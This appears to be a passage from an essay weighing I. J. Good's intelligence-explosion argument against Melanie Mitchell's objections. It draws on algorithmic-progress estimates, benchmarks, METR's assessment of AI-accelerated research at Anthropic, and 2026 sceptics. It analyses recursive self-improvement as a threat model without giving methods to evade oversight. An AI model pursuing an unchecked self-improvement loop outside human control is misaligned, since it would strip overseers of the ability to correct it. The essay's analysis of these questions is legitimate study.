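The result supports Good's second premise in the sense his argument needs, that a machine with enough intellectual ability could do design work. Designing algorithms is part of designing better machines, and a model with no body did some algorithm design that leading specialists had not managed. So at least some original design work doesn't require a body.

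It is only a small part of what the loop requires. The saving is tiny in practice. Ignoring overheads, the new method would take less than 2 percent fewer steps for a list of a billion numbers, and it would halve the work only once the list reached about 10^376 numbers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams say the exponents can certainly be improved, but nothing in the paper makes an AI system better at designing AI systems. A proof is also unusually easy to check, whereas designing a better AI system involves expensive experiments with ambiguous results, and someone has to decide what counts as better.

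The result also doesn't refute embodied cognition as an account of where concepts come from. The model learned from text written by people, and may have acquired concepts that they first formed by moving around and handling things. Such concepts are enough for Good's argument if they let the machine do the work.

### Mitchell's view in 2026

By March 2026, Mitchell had softened her position on whether intelligence needs a body. In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, Riley (2026) interviewed her about what AI systems still lack. She mentioned the view that nothing can be intelligent without a body and said, "I'm agnostic on that", but added that having one "certainly makes learning more efficient". This is compatible with Good's argument, because an inefficient learner can often compensate with more data, and language models train on far more text than anyone could read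 in a lifetime. Inefficiency would matter more where data are scarce or each experiment is expensive, as in robotics.

She also told Riley that human generality comes more from people's "social embedding" than from their individual intelligence. The 3SUM result fits her view quite well. The model built on Coppersmith's method, which used an identity found by Arnold Schönhage, and its result's consequences for other problems depended on many years of work by other researchers. But the model could get this earlier work from text, without belonging to a community of mathematicians.

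In *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay published in The Yale Review that June, Mitchell still listed embodiment among the differences between people and language models. She added that people are curious, have drives of their own and a sense of self, and mostly care about the consequences of what they do. She acknowledged that AI systems had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. She also agreed that language contains an enormous amount of information about the physical and social worlds. But she thought the models' strange and inconsistent errors showed that any internal picture they have of the world is unlike ours.

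She may well be right about that, but it is a weaker objection to Good than her 2019 argument, because a machine whose picture of the world is unlike ours could still be very good at designing machines. In 2019 she doubted that general intelligence could exist without humanlike limitations.

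## Whether AI progress feeds on itself: Mitchell's doubts and the record since 2019

Mitchell's argument about human traits does little to weaken the case for Good's loop, but she has also questioned whether AI is improving in the way the optimists think. In her 2019 book she doubts the trends behind Kurzweil's dates, and in later work she doubts that better test scores bring machines closer to general intelligence. AI systems have since started to do a good deal of AI research, so researchers can now look for the loop directly.

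### Hardware and software

Chapter 3 of the book raises two objections to Kurzweil's curve. Hardware may not keep improving exponentially, and software has not shown the same exponential progress as hardware.

Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy the capacity of a human brain (10^16 calculations per second) in 2023, which gives a rough check on the first. Nvidia's RTX 4090, the fastest consumer graphics card of that year, cost $1,599 at launch and performed about 8.3 × 10^13 standard 32-bit calculations per second. That is about 5 × 10^13 for $1,000, or roughly 1/200 of the forecast. In the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that AI programs can often use, it is about 1/24. Kurzweil's forecast was therefore too high by about five to eight doublings.

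Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, found that the number of calculations a dollar buys on graphics chips had doubled about every two and a half years since 2006. This growth is still exponential, but much slower than the yearly doubling Kurzweil relied on. Mitchell's doubt was well founded, but it mattered less for AI than she might have expected, because companies trained their models on tens of thousands of expensive chips instead of waiting for cheaper ones.

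Her objection about software has held up less well. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. By that measure, software improved faster than hardware.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) disputed what this means. The earlier work implied a gain of about 22,000-fold over the period. When they tested the main innovations on small models and added estimates for the rest, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the remainder came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the amount of computing. At large scale, they could account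 for a 6,930-fold gain.

Even a 100-fold gain over eleven years would mean that the computing needed halved about every 20 months, which is hardly stagnation. Mitchell could fairly reply that training with less computing doesn't make software more brainlike. But the dispute matters for whether AI progress can feed on itself, because if the big improvements only show up in big models, an AI system looking for them needs a lot of computing power to test its ideas, however clever it is.

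### Mitchell's forecasts and two benchmarks

In 2019, Mitchell predicted that general AI was "many decades, if not centuries" away, an unusually long timeline even then. Her 2021 paper cites surveys from 2016 and 2018 in which the typical AI researcher gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040 to 2060.

Mitchell also made a prediction in her book that is easier to check. In *Ten Years Away*, a review of the book, Kassan quotes her as finding it "extremely unlikely" that machines could ever match people at translation and reading comprehension by learning exclusively from online data, with essentially no real understanding. Language models trained mainly on such data, then refined with human feedback, now do both very well. Either her prediction was wrong or the models understand more than she thought possible, and neither possibility supports her case.

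Two benchmarks show how fast things have moved:

- The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, when the best agent managed 2.5 percent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.
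- ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments and leaves it to work out what to do. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent, according to two posts by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

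Neither result shows that general AI has arrived, and "many decades" have not passed. But her 2019 remark that superintelligence was nowhere on the horizon looks wrong. The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, doubts that superintelligence is imminent but thinks responsible sceptics must allow that it might be. He cites measurements of the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019, and has doubled every three to four months since 2024.

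### From the monkey to jagged intelligence

Mitchell's general reply to numbers like these is the first of the four fallacies she described in 2021. She argued that people see a machine do something amazing in a narrow area and assume the whole field is that much closer to general AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", and his brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

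Mitchell gave three examples of systems that people had hailed as first steps towards general intelligence: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz program Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. She was right about the first two, whose methods led nowhere near it. GPT-3 has a stronger claim to be a first step. Its successors use the same basic design, with a great deal of added training, and they write software, prove theorems and hold conversations.

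By June 2026, Mitchell was making the point differently, writing in The Yale Review that AI has "jagged intelligence", meaning that it excels at some problems but fails surprisingly at similar ones. She thinks one skill doesn't predict another in AI as it often does in people, so we can infer less from an AI's high score than from a person's.

One of her examples is a school maths problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, since the small ones still count, but researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details like this made every model they tested do substantially worse. Those models are now a year or more old, which is a long time in this field, but the worry behind the example still applies. Mitchell also described a network that learned to recognise malignant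 skin lesions partly by noticing rulers, which doctors often place beside suspicious ones. A benchmark that counts only right answers wouldn't reveal that shortcut.

The two newer benchmarks meet some of her objections. Freelance projects are much closer to real work than exam questions, and unfamiliar environments are harder to pass from memory. But a freelance project still comes with a client's description of what to make, and companies could practise on games like those in ARC-AGI-3 once they knew the format. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent when ARC Prize ran it on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, 30 points above its score on the standard one. A person's score might vary with the setup too, but probably not by that much.

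The most spectacular AI results of 2026 were in mathematics, and they may count against Mitchell less than they seem to. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. But in 2021 Mitchell had already listed complex mathematical problems among the things that are hard for people and relatively easy for machines. Her example of something far beyond AI was charades. A machine could be bad at charades and still drive Good's loop, but at least the parts of AI research that hold progress back would have to be more like mathematics than charades.

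### Returns to research effort

Mitchell came closest to describing the loop herself in her 2019 essay. She wrote that people who expect superintelligence imagine a machine that uses its logical abilities "to make discoveries that increase its cognitive power". She called this speculation but didn't ask how much cognitive power each discovery would add.

Defenders of the intelligence explosion have spent much more time on that question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that it was the central one.

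Eth and Davidson (2025), of the research group Forethought, made this measurable in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They used a number, r, for how many times AI software doubles in efficiency whenever the total research effort put into it doubles. Suppose that machines do all the research and that their research speed rises in step with the software:

- If r = 2, total effort has to grow only 1.4 times to double the software. Research is now twice as fast, so each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the last.
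- If r = 1, each doubling takes the same time.
- If r = 1/2, total effort has to quadruple for each doubling, and each takes twice as long as the last.

So the loop accelerates only if r is above 1. (In the growth equation for Good's argument, this corresponds to p = 2 − 1/r.) Eth and Davidson thought the evidence suggested that r could well be above 1, in which case feedback might overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. But much of that evidence came from periods when people did the research and their computing power was growing, so it may not apply to a laboratory run by machines with a fixed stock of chips.

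Time is another constraint. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each generation of AI took six months to build, and successive generations improved on the last by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16, the total gain after two years would be 1,024 times. This is faster than exponential growth, but it would never become infinite, because each generation would still take six months. Developers currently spend months training a large model, so Good's machines would need a much quicker way of making their successors to reach infinite growth. Without one, they could still leave people far behind, which is all Good said they would do.

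### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best direct evidence on the loop so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

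METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest set of figures. Each one compares progress since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025:

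| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has gone from 1 to 1.9, AI would be responsible for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

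Outsiders can't check that attribution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR also saw no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. The result didn't surprise him, but he noted that others had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

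In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more:

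1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If compute grows as before, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. (That is what you get if software supplied between half and two thirds of past progress.) Allowing for uncertainty, she used a range of 2 to 3.
2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the required speedup in labour is the square of the speedup in software, so about 4 to 9 times.
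3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. This pushes the figure to perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar speedup of about 12 times, although people are not very good at judging how much a tool speeds them up. Cotra thought the acceleration could compound extremely quickly, and that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year.

Her calculation also illustrates the case against an explosion. A tenfold speedup in labour only doubles the pace of progress, because the limit on experiments prevents most of the gain. By the same reasoning, quadrupling the original pace would take a labour speedup of about 30 to 50 times, even if new ideas didn't get harder to find. Better models may provide that speedup, but it would be hard to achieve.

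What METR saw may also have a simpler explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length by rewarding correct answers. Nobody credited that jump to AI coding assistants, which weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's jump came in late 2025 and looked similar, with progress steady before it and steady but faster after it. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off benefit later.

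This seems a serious possibility, especially since the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. But METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist didn't, and it attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. The next year or so should help settle the question, because Anthropic's pace should keep rising if the loop is strong but stay at about its present level if the benefit was a one-off.

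### The sceptics of 2026

Ramez Naam writes about technology, usually as an optimist. In September 2026, he accepted in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) that AI was already helping to improve itself, but calculated that the feedback would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" just to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argued that ideas get harder to find, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

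Naam also wrote that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report six weeks later weakens that point without refuting it, since twice the old pace is acceleration but not obviously a runaway. His main argument still stands, because Anthropic's progress still depends on growing supplies of chips and money from outside, and METR's figures don't show what would happen if those stopped growing. Naam said that he could be wrong, and that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

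Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected to a different step. In a note that September, he argued that people were conflating several things that don't follow from one another: handing tasks to AI, automating a whole process, making faster progress, and setting off an intelligence explosion. His main precedent was software, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship products only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are much better off.

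Narayanan expects research to go the same way, with AI taking over whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the work in between, which is hard to specify but essential. If people still have to do 10 percent of the work at their old speed, research can go at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. Still, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine learning researchers, he said the loop deserved to be taken seriously and might even bring a discontinuity in AI's effects.

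METR's finding is awkward for him because it concerns the pace of progress, a later link in his chain than the number of tasks AI does. But METR measured progress mostly on tasks with clear answers. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argued that current training methods improve AI's performance on exactly these tasks, because a program can check the answers. He described an experiment that gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers and had the papers' human authors grade the results. The agents could handle the mechanics of setting up an experiment, but they did badly at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and recognising when to start again. Narayanan had found similar limits in his own research, but he chose not to rest his argument on them because developers might soon overcome them.

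Mitchell made a version of Narayanan's argument in June, quoting him and his co-author Sayash Kapoor. Companies test AI on separate tasks, she wrote, but most jobs require people to understand how the tasks fit together and to adapt to change. She recalled that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but ten years later there is a shortage of them.

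Her essay is about employment and doesn't discuss recursive self-improvement, and she doesn't appear to have published anything on that subject elsewhere in 2026. But her point applies to AI researchers as well as to radiologists. It is a better objection to Good than the one about emotions and bodies, because it concerns the work his machines would have to do. She has not made Naam's argument about diminishing returns or the one about the computing power that experiments need. Both would apply even to a machine with no gaps in its abilities.
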